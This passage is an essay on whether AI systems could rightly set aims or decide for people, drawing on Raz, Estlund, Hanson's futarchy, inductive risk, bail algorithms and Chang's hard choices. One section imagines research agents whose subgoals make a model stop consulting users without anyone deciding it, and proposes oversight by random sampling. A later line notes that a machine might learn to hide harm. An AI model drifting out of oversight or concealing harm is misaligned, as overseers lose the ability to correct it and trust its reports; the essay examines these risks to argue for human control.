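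When Raz calls the order "binding", he means that it replaces her own reasons on the matter rather than being weighed alongside them. Some invented figures show why this is attractive. Suppose a machine is right about whether to leave 90% of the time, she is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 34% of cases (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), and the machine will be right in about four-fifths of those. If she always obeys, she is right 90% of the time. If she follows her own view in half the disagreements, and chooses which half no better than chance, she is right only 80% of the time. Raz lets her disobey when an order is clearly wrong, since she can notice a glaring mistake without rethinking every case.

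Raz had governments and other human authorities in mind, but his thesis doesn't depend on the authority being human. A machine that forecast floods well enough could satisfy it for evacuation orders. The thesis might even extend to the town's aims. Raz requires an authority to base its directives on reasons that people already have, and Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz thinks people can have reasons without believing that they do. The residents may have more reason to protect the frail than they have ever admitted. If a machine weighed such reasons better than the council did, it would have a claim to choose the aim as well as the means, though whether a machine could know such reasons is a separate question.

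Any authority the machine gained would cover some people and not others. On Raz's account, an order binds only those who do better by obeying it, so a retired hydrologist on the riverbank might have no duty to obey the machine. Raz accepted the same result for governments and doubted that any state has all the authority it claims.

Raz wrote in 2006 that an authority's subjects must be able to know that it is legitimate. Residents could check a machine's evacuation orders against the floods that followed, but they could not check its aims this way, because nobody can score an aim as they can score a forecast with the Brier score. Kirby argues that Raz cannot consistently keep this requirement, because he needs it to show that people who obey an authority still rely on their own judgement, but must drop it to defend governments that promote true values among citizens who reject them. Without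 the requirement, a machine could have rightful authority over people who had no way to know that it did.

Other critics doubt that someone has authority over you just because you would do better by obeying them. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better to treat her instructions as binding. The adviser still can't demand obedience, and a client who ignores her doesn't have to answer to her for it. Raz replied that the power to impose a duty is different from a right to obedience. Thomas Christiano adapts a harder case from Bernard Williams. George, who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he would run it worse than any other candidate. He slows production most by taking the job and following orders, so the thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests,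 as a natural lesson, that authority also needs a minimally just system around it, which a machine's good results would not provide by themselves.

### Where deciding for oneself counts more

Raz himself limited the thesis with what he called the independence condition, under which an authority can bind people only where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. In one illustration, government psychologists could direct a man called Alf towards better friendships than he would choose. It would still be better for Alf to choose his own friends, even if he chose some badly.

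Kirby links this to Raz's view that people partly create what is valuable in their lives through the projects and relationships they take up. A woman who decides to become a nurse gives herself reasons she did not have before, such as a reason to care about a particular ward. If an aim is right for her partly because she took it up, a machine can't fully identify it in advance and give it to her.

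This protects the cancer patient well, but it does less for the voter. In a town of ten thousand voters, someone who loses her vote loses very little power to shape her own life. The political philosopher Anna Stilz suggests that the voter has another interest, in living under institutions that reflect her judgements and priorities. Without such institutions, Stilz argues, large parts of a person's life can come to seem hostile and beyond her grasp. A machine that closely tracked residents' priorities might satisfy some of that interest, but the cancelled election showed that matching people's views is different from letting them decide.

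Raz's independence condition gives almost no reason to leave this choice to the water company's directors, because hardly anyone shapes who they are by setting a utility's five-year aim. If a machine would choose better for the owners and customers, his theory gives little reason to prefer the directors. A case for keeping them would need another basis, such as having somebody who can answer for the choice.

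### "What makes you boss?"

In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, the philosopher David Estlund supposes that some citizens know better than others what ought to be done, and that they would honestly do it. He denies that this gives them the right to rule. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowing better to having authority the expert/boss fallacy.

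Estlund thinks that getting from knowledge to power requires a further premise, which must survive every "qualified" objection. A qualified objection is roughly a reasonable one, though it may be mistaken. A man's refusal to obey any government that does not make him king would not count, but his doubt that the pope knows best how to govern would, even if the pope does know best. By the same standard, a citizen's doubt that a company's AI system should set her country's aims is reasonable, so the system would lack authority even if it were the best judge available.

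Estlund tests his view against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give everyone at least one vote and educated people more. It is hard to deny that education helps people to govern well. One traditional defence of giving everyone a say rests on Aristotle's observation that even the wisest person usually decides better after deliberating with others. But Estlund points out that the wise could listen to everybody and then be the only ones to vote. A machine could similarly use what residents say at a public hearing and then make the decision itself, so the value of residents' knowledge gives them a claim to speak but not to decide.

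His own answer is that educated people may share a bias that cancels the benefit of their education, and that a reasonable person could suspect this without being able to prove it. The same suspicion would be fair about a machine, because the digital twins described earlier were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. A system with that fault might set aims that suited those people best.

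Estlund assumes his standard without arguing for it, and he leaves open which objections are qualified. The standard may also rule out too much, because reasonable people can object to majority rule as well. His opponent in the debate, the economist Bryan Caplan, said that a majority bosses people around just as much as a panel of economists would. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agrees that both are bosses but says that his question is not rhetorical, because some bosses have a good answer to it. In his later book *Democratic Authority*, he argues that democracy has a good answer because it finds good policies more often than chance would, and no more accurate method is acceptable to every qualified point of view. A machine might eventually meet the standard too, because doubts that are reasonable today might stop being reasonable if it governed well somewhere for generations.

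The political philosopher Jason Brennan has the strongest reply, because he starts by accepting Estlund's point. In an extract on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he says that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but that this doesn't entitle her to force a diet on him. His case for rule by the competent starts from the claim that people who are ignorant or irrational about politics have no right to exercise power over others. Similarly, he says, a defendant can object to jurors who ignored the evidence without claiming a right to the best jurors in the country. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, in which Caplan praises the argument, gives Brennan's conclusion that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote.

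Brennan is right that a ballot differs from a patient's refusal. The man who turns down chemotherapy mainly risks his own life, whereas a council that neglects the levee may drown children who never had a vote. But a council's bad decisions don't by themselves justify handing its authority to a machine, because the town could elect a different council or give the present one better forecasts. Much of the ignorance that worries Brennan is also about what policies will do. A voter who doesn't know how a tariff works may still know that she prefers a secure job to cheaper clothes.

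Better judges may also face worse options. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that the available choices can depend on who is choosing, so the second-best option in a good set can beat the best option in a poor one. Residents who had voted to turn their street into a meadow might give up their houses willingly, but if a machine imposed the meadow, they might fight it in court for years. A council's second-best plan might then be worth 7, while the best plan a machine could impose might be worth 6.

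### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

If people are entitled to set aims but are poor at predicting what will serve them, an institution could let voters choose the aims and leave the predictions to somebody else. The economist Robin Hanson designed such an institution in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007) and named it futarchy. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines a system for aggregating values with one for aggregating information, that the second works badly, and that he would replace only that one.

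Hanson wrote about nations, but the flood town can show the steps. The council first defines a measure of welfare, which for a country might be economic output with other goods added. The town's index runs from 0 to 100 and combines survival, health and income. Somebody then proposes raising the levee, and two markets open. In one, traders buy and sell a contract that pays a dollar for each point on the index in ten years if the town raises the levee. The other market's contract pays the same way if the town doesn't. If the first trades at $62 and the second at $58, the traders expect the levee to add four points, and the proposal becomes law. The market for the rejected option cancels its trades and refunds the money. Ten years later, an agency measures the index and the remaining contracts pay out.

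The two prices are conditional forecasts, so they could mislead in the same way as the forecasts about Newsom and Ocasio-Cortez. The danger is smaller if the decision depends only on the prices, because adopting a policy then reveals little that traders did not already know. AI could make such a system much cheaper to run. In *The AI superforecasters are here*, Alexander expects hundreds of AI agents to bet on each question in future prediction markets, including questions that now attract too little money to be worth an expert's time.

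One objection is that voters must choose the measure before they know which policies it will lead to. Suppose traders work out that the index would rise most if the town moved its nursing home forty miles away. Families realise only after the move that the index doesn't count visits. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts, for a related reason, that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. People often discover what they value by learning what they would have to give up for it.

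Hanson has two partial answers. Elected representatives would keep managing the measure after defining it, so they could add visits to it. He would also let the measure include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, as well as results, so the town could subtract points for moving anyone against her will. Both provisions would help with any omission that somebody notices, but the nursing home may have moved before anybody notices this one.

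Another objection is that people corrupt a measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tended to break down when governments relied on them for control, and the general point is now called Goodhart's law. If the index counts deaths inside the town boundary, moving frail people out of town raises the score whether or not they live longer. A market would not correct this, because traders make money by predicting the index. They would favour such a policy as readily as one that led the measuring agency to inflate its figures.

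The problem arises even when everyone is honest. Suppose the true benefits of proposed policies and the errors in measuring them vary equally and both follow a bell curve. Then on average half of any winning score is error. The best of ten proposals will score about 2.2 and be worth 1.1, while the best of a thousand will score about 4.6 and be worth 2.3. The wider search still finds a better policy, but the gap between score and worth doubles. Once people design proposals to exploit the errors, a wider search may not even find better ones. Cheap AI forecasting would make it easy to search through thousands of proposals.

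In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* Hanson proposes that the agencies measuring welfare should overlap and be monitored enough to deter most corruption, and be independent enough that changes elsewhere in government would not systematically shift the values they report. Courts could strike down some changes to the definition of welfare. He also argues that anyone who already recommends policies because statistics suggest they will raise national output should be willing to accept similar advice from markets. That is fair to economists who rely heavily on output. But a minister who sees that a policy has raised output and made people miserable can drop it at once, while under futarchy the representatives must first find a way to include that misery in the measure of welfare.

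### Advice that leaves the vote alone

Alexander proposes a looser arrangement. If a voter asks whom to choose for president, he thinks the AI should describe what the world might look like under each candidate and then discuss "which of these worlds you think is better", rather than name a candidate. He would treat private decisions similarly. The AI might tell someone who asked whether to marry that the couple had an 85% chance of divorcing within five years, but it would not answer yes or no.

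| | Futarchy | Alexander's voting advice |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | A formal measure of welfare | A choice between described futures |
| When they supply it | Before seeing the forecasts | After seeing the forecasts |
| What settles the policy | Market prices | The vote |
| What can go wrong unnoticed | The measure leaves something out | The description leaves something out |

The voter can compare two whole futures without first writing down how much a recession matters relative to a war, and she may find that she minds something she had never thought of. This answers the objection about fixing the measure early, and because there is no official score, people have less to game.

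But the machine must select what to describe. Alexander worries that companies, governments or the training data could bias the forecasts, and he suggests prediction markets, since a biased forecaster would lose money to an accurate one. Markets can penalise false forecasts, but they can't penalise a system for leaving out relevant ones. Suppose one system describes each candidate's likely effect on jobs and prices, and another describes the effect on prisons and rivers. Every forecast could be accurate, and the same voter could still prefer a different candidate depending on which system she used. Being able to ask about whatever she liked and compare several systems would protect her better, though she can only ask about things that occur to her.

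Alexander's own conduct shows that a forecast need not decide what someone aims for. Two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. His movement had recently put money and energy into such a treaty, and he did not give up on it. He doubted that the systems were reliable on so unusual a question. He could also have accepted the figures and carried on, if he thought the treaty would do enough good to justify pursuing a one-in-fifty chance. Elsewhere in the essay he is less strict about leaving choices to people, and hopes for AI advisers "telling us what to do, what policies to vote for".

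### How far up the chain of aims

Most aims serve larger ones. The town places sensors to warn of floods, and warns of floods to save lives. Nobody thinks residents must vote on where each sensor goes, so people can hand over some of these choices without giving up the right to set the town's aims. AI laboratories now have to decide which choices they can hand over in this way, because their systems do much of the work of building the next ones.

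According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people "still set our research priorities", choose which lines of work to follow up, and decide when to enlarge, halt or release a system. The company's research organisation was by then using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. OpenAI classified the agents' output and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of it. That is weak evidence about who directs the research, because the share is measured in tokens, the units of text that a model produces, and a decision to abandon a line of research can take far fewer tokens than a program. OpenAI also reports that agents still need a good deal of steering. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

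In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude was "leading" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. An Anthropic essay from June, summarised by gentic.news, compared people's and models' choices of the next step in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic still judged people better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends. The Decoder reports that the company sees itself on a path where AI multiplies what a small firm can do while people keep control of its direction.

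The two companies' claims are compatible, since people could set every priority while machines led a quarter of the work done to meet them. Both companies are reporting on themselves and have reasons to appear advanced and in control, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Neither claim shows how much the machines influence the priorities through the work they lead.

That influence could be large even if every agent does as it is told. Imagine that the people at a laboratory decide to make a model more reliable on long tasks. An agent adopts the subgoal of raising the share of test tasks that the model finishes. It discovers that the model finishes more tasks when it asks the user fewer questions, so the agent makes reducing questions the next subgoal. Six months later the model completes more tasks and hardly ever consults anyone. Each subgoal served the one above it, but nobody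 at the laboratory decided that the model should consult people less. When the staff meet to set new priorities, they will mostly choose among projects that look promising because of the agents' earlier choices.

It is not enough for people to set only the top-level aim, because "save lives" or "make it reliable" allows many things they would have refused. But they cannot approve every subgoal when the agents do three times as much work as the staff. A workable rule might be that a subgoal needs fresh authorisation when people who share the aim could reasonably disagree about it, or when it would be hard to undo. Deciding where to put a sensor would rarely need authorisation, but having the police carry unwilling residents out of their homes would, even if it served the aim of fewest deaths very well.

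With thousands of subgoals, a machine will probably have to apply the rule, and it would then determine which subgoals people see. Staff can check it by sampling the subgoals they were not sent. If agents adopt 1,000 subgoals and refer 20 of them to the staff, the staff can examine 50 of the other 980 at random. If five of those 50 should have been referred, then about 98 of the 980 probably should have been, and the machine is making many decisions that nobody authorised it to make.

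## What better forecasts leave of a tradeoff

A council that has authorised an aim still has to decide what it will give up to achieve it. It gives up some things only because nobody knows what the river will do. If the town evacuates and the river stays low, a better forecast would have avoided the evacuation altogether. But opening a floodgate upstream may save people on the lowest street and ruin the farmers whose fields it floods, and the council would face that choice even if it knew exactly how high the river would rise. Better prediction reduces tradeoffs between errors, such as a needless evacuation and a missed flood, much more than it reduces tradeoffs between goods, such as lives and livelihoods.

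### The flood town's threshold

Suppose an evacuation costs the town $2 million, mostly in transport and lost trade, and averts a loss of $40 million if the river tops the levee. The $40 million includes a sum for the lives saved. If p is the probability of a flood, evacuating averts 40p million on average, so it is worth its cost when

40p > 2, or p > 2/40 = 5%

This 5% is the decision threshold, the probability above which the town should act. The hydrologist's forecast is 8%, so the town should evacuate. Evacuating costs $2 million and prevents an average of $3.2 million in losses.

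One councillor objects that the figures omit the distress of people who have to leave their beds. She values that distress at another $2 million, which raises the cost of an evacuation to $4 million and the threshold to 4/40, or 10%. At the same 8% forecast, the town should now stay.

A better forecast can end this dispute even if no one changes their mind about distress. Suppose the present system forecasts an 8% chance of a flood on each of 100 nights, and the river floods on eight of them. A new system gives ten of those nights a 71% chance of a flood and the other 90 a 1% chance.

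| Forecast for the 100 nights | Evacuations if the council ignores distress | Evacuations if it counts distress at $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8% every night | 100 | 0 |
| 71% on ten nights, 1% on 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Certain every night | 8 | 8 |

With the new system, the councillors would disagree only if one of them priced an evacuation below $0.4 million or above $28.4 million. If the forecasts were certain, any price below $40 million would lead to the same eight evacuations, so the council's choice of threshold would no longer matter. Once the council has agreed on the costs, a machine can calculate the threshold, and people give up less by leaving that step to the machine as forecasts improve.

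The weight given to distress can still matter when the forecast is certain, because leaving home is just as frightening when the flood does come. A councillor who weighed the distress at more than $38 million would keep everyone at home even then. Hardly anyone would weigh the distress of a night in a school gym that heavily, but the nursing home is a closer case. Suppose the staff know that its ground floor will flood. If they take all forty residents away by bus, everyone will live, but many will spend weeks confused and frightened among strangers. If they carry them upstairs instead, one will die and the rest will stay in the home they know. Even with a perfect forecast, the staff still have to decide how much suffering outweighs a death.

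Earlier forecasts can ease even this kind of choice. With three days' warning, the staff could move the residents in daylight, a few at a time, with their own nurses and belongings. That would be better than either of the other options, though somebody would still have to weigh any distress the move caused.

### Values inside the forecast

These sums treat the 8% as free of values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot stay neutral in this way, because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk,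 meaning the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, then accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. He argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave other people to act on them. The hydrologist does this when she says 8%. The mayor can compare her figure with the town's threshold, and a farmer deciding whether to move his hay can compare it with his own. AI forecasters fit Jeffrey's description even better, because developers can train and test them with the Brier score, which ignores the consequences of a mistake.

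Rudner had anticipated this reply, and said that a scientist who reports a probability of 8% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 8%. That seems weak, since someone can be 8% confident of a flood without accepting any hypothesis about her own confidence. Heather Douglas gave a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that value choices enter earlier, when scientists choose their methods and decide how to describe their evidence. Her examples come from research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in which pathologists looked for tumours on slides of rats' livers. Some slides were borderline, and the pathologists had to decide whether to count them as tumours before anyone could calculate a probability. Counting them makes dioxin look more dangerous, so the government may regulate it needlessly, while leaving them out makes it look safer,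 so people may go on breathing it in.

The developers of an AI flood forecaster make similar choices. Suppose their records cover 100 nights like tonight. On eight of them the river entered people's homes, and on three more it ran down the street without entering any. The forecast is 8% if the developers count only the eight as floods and 11% if they count all eleven. 11% is above the threshold of the councillor who counts distress, so the town evacuates. The developers also have to decide which streets' records to use and how to determine whether a flood happened, for example by a gauge on the bridge or by water in a living room.

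A forecaster can report separate figures for any distinction that somebody has noticed and recorded, so Jeffrey's supporters could say that the developers should report both 8% for water in homes and 3% for water only in the street. But no forecaster can report every distinction that might matter to someone. Henschen argues in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* that Douglas and others have not refuted Jeffrey. He may be right that a forecaster can state a probability without weighing the consequences of error, but she still has to choose which event to give a probability for, and this choice will suit some users better than others. In a later essay Douglas observes that scientists seldom discuss such choices in their papers. Forecasting competitions do publish the rules for resolving each question, but users can rarely see what developers left out of the data.

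### The judges' menu

Research on bail shows how a better forecast can ease a tradeoff without settling it. Millions of times a year, American judges decide whether to jail a defendant until trial or let him go home, and the decision depends on what he would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict how defendants would behave if released, using past cases from New York City. They could see how released defendants had behaved, but not what jailed defendants would have done, so they used the fact that some judges are stricter than others with similar defendants. They had the algorithm choose more people to jail from among those whom lenient judges had released, then checked what those people had gone on to do.

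The judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and police rearrested 62.7%. Strict judges took their extra detainees from across the range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest people. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing 48.2% as many people, or jailed as many people as before and made the reduction 75.8% larger.

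In one simulation for the courts as a whole, using the algorithm's forecasts reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. A court could choose either, or something in between. The forecasts make these options possible, but they don't show how many people it is worth jailing to prevent one crime. A judge's strictness reflects her view on that question. The gains in the study come from ranking defendants better, which is a matter of prediction, so strict and lenient judges could both benefit.

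The study's main measure of "crime" was failing to appear in court, because New York law told judges to consider only that risk. Judges may have cared about other things, such as a defendant's job or children, so the study does not show that every departure from the algorithm's ranking was a mistake. But that does not explain well why they released nearly half of the riskiest people while jailing many safer ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *the use of algorithms in society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), blames "Current Offense Bias", judges' tendency to give too much weight to the present charge.

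With a perfect forecast, judges would never need to jail someone who would have behaved well. They would still have to decide whether preventing a theft from a shop justifies a month in jail, and whether they may jail a man at all for something he hasn't done yet.

### Three kinds of fairness

Errors in risk scores may also fall more heavily on one group than another. Journalists led by Julia Angwin found that COMPAS, a score American courts used to estimate the chance of a future arrest, was more likely to overstate the risk for black defendants and understate it for white ones. Other researchers replied that a given score meant the same chance of arrest for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* why both sides could be right.

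"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" considers three conditions that all sound like ways of treating two groups alike. The first, calibration, requires that in each group police go on to rearrest, for example, 20% of the people with a score of 20%. The second is that the people police will rearrest have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same holds for the people police will not rearrest. A simple calibrated score can break the other two conditions.

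| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 80% | 50 | 10 |
| People with a score of 20% | 50 | 90 |
| Share whom police later arrest | 50% | 26% |
| Average score of those they arrest | 68% | 38% |
| Average score of those they don't arrest | 32% | 22% |

Someone in group 1 who will stay out of trouble has an average score ten points higher than someone like him in group 2. Designing the score more cleverly cannot fix all of this. For any group, let b be the share whom police will arrest, P the average score of those people and Q the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b, so

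bP + (1 − b)Q = b, or Q = (1 − P) × b/(1 − b)

If b differs between the groups, P and Q can each be the same in both groups only when P is 1 and Q is 0, which means the forecast is perfect. So the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal arrest rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the arrest rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

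The tradeoff is over which kind of error a court should equalize across the groups, and perfect forecasts would make no errors. Even then, a court that jailed everyone with a high score would jail more of group 1. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on why the arrest rates differ. If police patrol one neighbourhood much more heavily, even a perfect forecast of arrests will be a biased forecast of crimes.

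### When reasons run out

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some choices remain hard when there is nothing left to find out. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she imagines someone tasting lemon sorbet and apple pie and finding that neither tastes better to her. If the two were equally good, a dollop of whipped cream that improves the pie would make it better than the sorbet, but the taster may still find that neither is better. Chang concludes that the original pie and the sorbet are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options are on a par when they differ greatly in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

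Ignorance can't easily explain this example, because the diner has tasted both desserts and is the authority on what tastes good to her. Chang extends the idea to careers and marriages, where it is less secure. Someone choosing between law and philosophy knows little about how either life would go, and a good enough forecast might show that one was better for her. Chang accepts that people facing hard choices are usually also uncertain. If she is right, forecasts will make some of these choices easy, but in others the person will see both lives clearly and still have no stronger reason to choose one over the other.

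Other philosophers, including John Broome, attribute such cases to indeterminacy. Chang objects that if this were right, it would be fine to settle them arbitrarily, such as by flipping a coin, which seems wrong for a choice of career. She thinks that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, they can commit to one option and thereby give themselves a new reason for it. A woman who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy may then have most reason to become a philosopher, though she has no more reason than before to expect to enjoy it. She could also drift into philosophy without committing to it, which Chang considers permissible but a waste of her power to choose.

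The decision rule from the start cannot represent parity, because it gives every outcome a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, therefore wants machines that recognise hard choices and ask a person to make them. A machine might predict the person's commitment, but Chang thinks that human and machine values will drift apart if nobody actually commits, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an account of Chang's 2025 talk. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compares a machine that settles such choices to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, where each decision may be reasonable but the child ends up living a life that the parents made.

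Chang also says there that current AI needs a fundamental redesign to recognise parity. Wang (2025) agrees in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives can't tell when options are incommensurable, and adds that putting a person in the loop is often not enough. But a fairly simple program can reproduce the pattern of the sorbet and the pie. Suppose it scores the town's two plans out of ten.

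| Plan | Safety | Keeping neighbours together | Total if safety counts for 40% | Total if safety counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the levee | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Meadow | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Improved meadow | 8.2 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

If the council accepts any weight between 40% and 60%, the program can rank the improved meadow above the original one, but it can't rank either meadow against the levee, so it could refer that choice to the council. Chang would call this an incomplete ranking. She distinguishes it from parity because she thinks a coin toss may settle a choice when the ranking is incomplete. That difference matters little if the developers tell the program to ask the council instead of tossing a coin. Choosing the range of weights is harder, because a wide range would send the council almost every decision and a narrow one almost none. Whoever sets the range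 therefore also decides which choices count as hard enough to refer.

Chang's better argument against handing over these choices is that nobody can commit on another person's behalf. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) doubt that robots can make such commitments at all, but even if a machine could commit itself to philosophy, that would not commit the woman to it. Chang's argument works best for choices about one's own life. A town has no single will, so the nearest it can come to a commitment is probably a vote, and the losing side may not feel committed to the result.

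### The case for consistency

Chang thinks two people can face the same options, choose differently and both choose well. By contrast, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and Sunstein study unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, which they call "noise". strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes a test at an insurance company in which underwriters priced identical policies. The median difference between two underwriters was 55%, as when one asks for $725 and the other for $1,275. Claims adjusters valuing identical claims differed by 43%. When the researchers asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in such judgements, the median answer was 10%.

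*Noise*, a 2016 article by Kahneman and three colleagues, argues that simple formulas often beat professionals mainly because a formula always gives the same output for the same input. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the bail and the fairness papers, writes that criminal court judges differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and that a single judge varies from day to day. Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm* (2022) argues for using algorithms in public agencies because they avoid this kind of inconsistency, but acknowledges that they can perpetuate discrimination in their data or in whatever they predict.

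The case for consistency is strongest when everyone shares an aim and the variation is error. An insurer gains nothing from charging one customer $725 and an identical customer $1,275. The case is weaker when the variation comes from a disagreement about values. Suppose two managers in the flood town take alternate nights, one using the 5% threshold and the other 10%. Over 100 nights with an 8% forecast, the town evacuates on 50 nights and stays put on the other 50, and the river floods on four nights in each group. The councillor who counts distress would put the cost at 50 × 4 + 4 × 40 = $360 million, compared with 8 × 40 = $320 million for never evacuating. A machine that always used the 5% threshold would evacuate the town every night, at a cost of $400 million, so by her standards it would do worse than the inconsistent managers.

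Language models are also less consistent than formulas. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a Llama model would give identical text the same verdict, but changed about 12% of its verdicts when the researchers added informal fillers. A GPT model changed about 2%, and newer or larger models were generally steadier. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording the instructions changed models' verdicts more than random variation did, especially when the models gave ratings. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 rarely varied when they judged the same dilemma repeatedly. However, small alterations to a dilemma changed models' verdicts more often when the models had already given different verdicts on it. Newer models may be steadier on such dilemmas too, but a town should test a model on the town's own contested cases before relying on its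 consistency.

Chang's argument and the argument from noise both apply when a public body must choose between goods and then treat many people alike. Suppose two families on the lowest street ask the town to buy their houses. One official thinks the town should get people out of danger and approves the first request. Another thinks it should keep neighbours together and refuses the second. Either policy might be reasonable, and if the two are on a par, no forecast will show which is better. The council has to commit to one, which a machine may then apply more evenly than the officials would. On Chang's account, a person can undo a commitment the next moment if she can no longer stand behind it. A council can change its mind too, but it owes the second family either the same policy as the first or an explanation of why the policy changed.

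## Who answers for the consequences

Somebody has to give the second family that explanation, and it need not be the official who turned them down. The town clerk may write the letter, the council may lose a lawsuit over it, and the family will still live on the lowest street. Owning the consequences can therefore mean explaining the decision, being legally liable for it or living with the harm, and different parties may do each. This complicates the argument, made by many writers, that people must make serious decisions because a machine cannot own the consequences.

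### Five relations to one harm

Suppose the false alarm that led to three nursing home residents dying on the buses happened because a gauge on the bridge had stuck at a high reading, so the warning system sent the evacuation order. Suppose also that an engineer at the supplier had known about the fault for a month but had signed the gauge off as working, and that the supplier's contract requires it to pay for any harm from a false alarm, whatever the cause.

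| Relation | What it means | Who, in the flood town |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Bringing it about, knowingly or not | The warning system |
| Being answerable | Having to justify the decision when others ask | The mayor |
| Being blameworthy | Deserving criticism for a fault | The engineer |
| Being liable | Having to pay or suffer a penalty | The supplier |
| Bearing the loss | Being worse off afterwards | The dead residents and their families |

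A man who drives drunk into his own garden wall stands in all five relations to the damage. Large organisations split these relations between different parties, often on purpose. Insurance moves the cost away from whoever was at fault, and ministers answer for departmental work they have never seen. A machine can already cause harm, so the dispute is about the next three relations.

### From "someone must answer" to "a person must decide"

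The common argument has three steps. A serious decision needs someone who answers for it. A machine can't answer for it, because nobody can blame or punish a machine. So a person must make the decision.

There are good reasons to want someone to answer for each decision. People who suffer harm want to know why it happened, officials who expect questions take more care, and the answers help others fix what went wrong. But sometimes it is enough for someone to answer for the whole arrangement. When a government drafts soldiers by lottery, nobody can say why one man's number came up and his brother's didn't, but the government answers for using a lottery and for running it honestly.

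The second step combines claims of different strength. A machine can give reasons for its output, though they may not be what produced it. Under present law it can't be a defendant. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that an AI has no legal personhood, intent or capacity, but a legislature could grant it personhood at any time. Blame is harder to settle, because blaming someone normally assumes that they can understand the complaint and care about it, and nobody has established whether a machine could.

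Even if the first two steps are right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A bus company answers for a driver who runs a red light, and a dog's owner answers for a bite, although neither the company nor the owner made the decision. The driver can also answer for himself, so that parallel is only partial. The dog can't, but someone is still liable for the bite. Dogs are unfit to decide who gets bail because they would decide badly, not because they can't answer for the result.

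The dog's owner can't give the dog's reasons for biting, but she can explain why the gate was open, which is enough for a bite. A defendant in jail awaiting trial can fairly demand the reasons for holding him in particular, and "the system is usually right" is not one of them. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that where an institution owes someone reasons, a person must be able to give and defend them. That person could make the decision herself, or examine a machine's reasons closely enough to adopt them as her own.

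### Making a machine pay

An AI system's inability to pay for harm it causes is the easiest obstacle to remove. The law already lets companies own property and owe debts, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. That year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not take it up.

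Insurance would compensate victims without requiring a new kind of legal person. Suppose the warning system runs in 200 towns and its errors cause, across all of them, an average of one $5 million loss a year. An annual premium of $25,000 per town, plus the insurer's own costs, would compensate every victim without anyone having to prove whose fault the error was.

It is harder to deter harm than to compensate for it. A fine on a company works because it hurts managers and shareholders, who can change what the company does. A fine on a machine's own fund would affect the machine only if it planned ahead to protect the fund, and such a machine might learn to hide harm as well as avoid it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, doubted that anyone could punish a machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Retraining a machine or switching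 it off may prevent further harm, but victims may not feel that anyone has been held to account for what happened to them.

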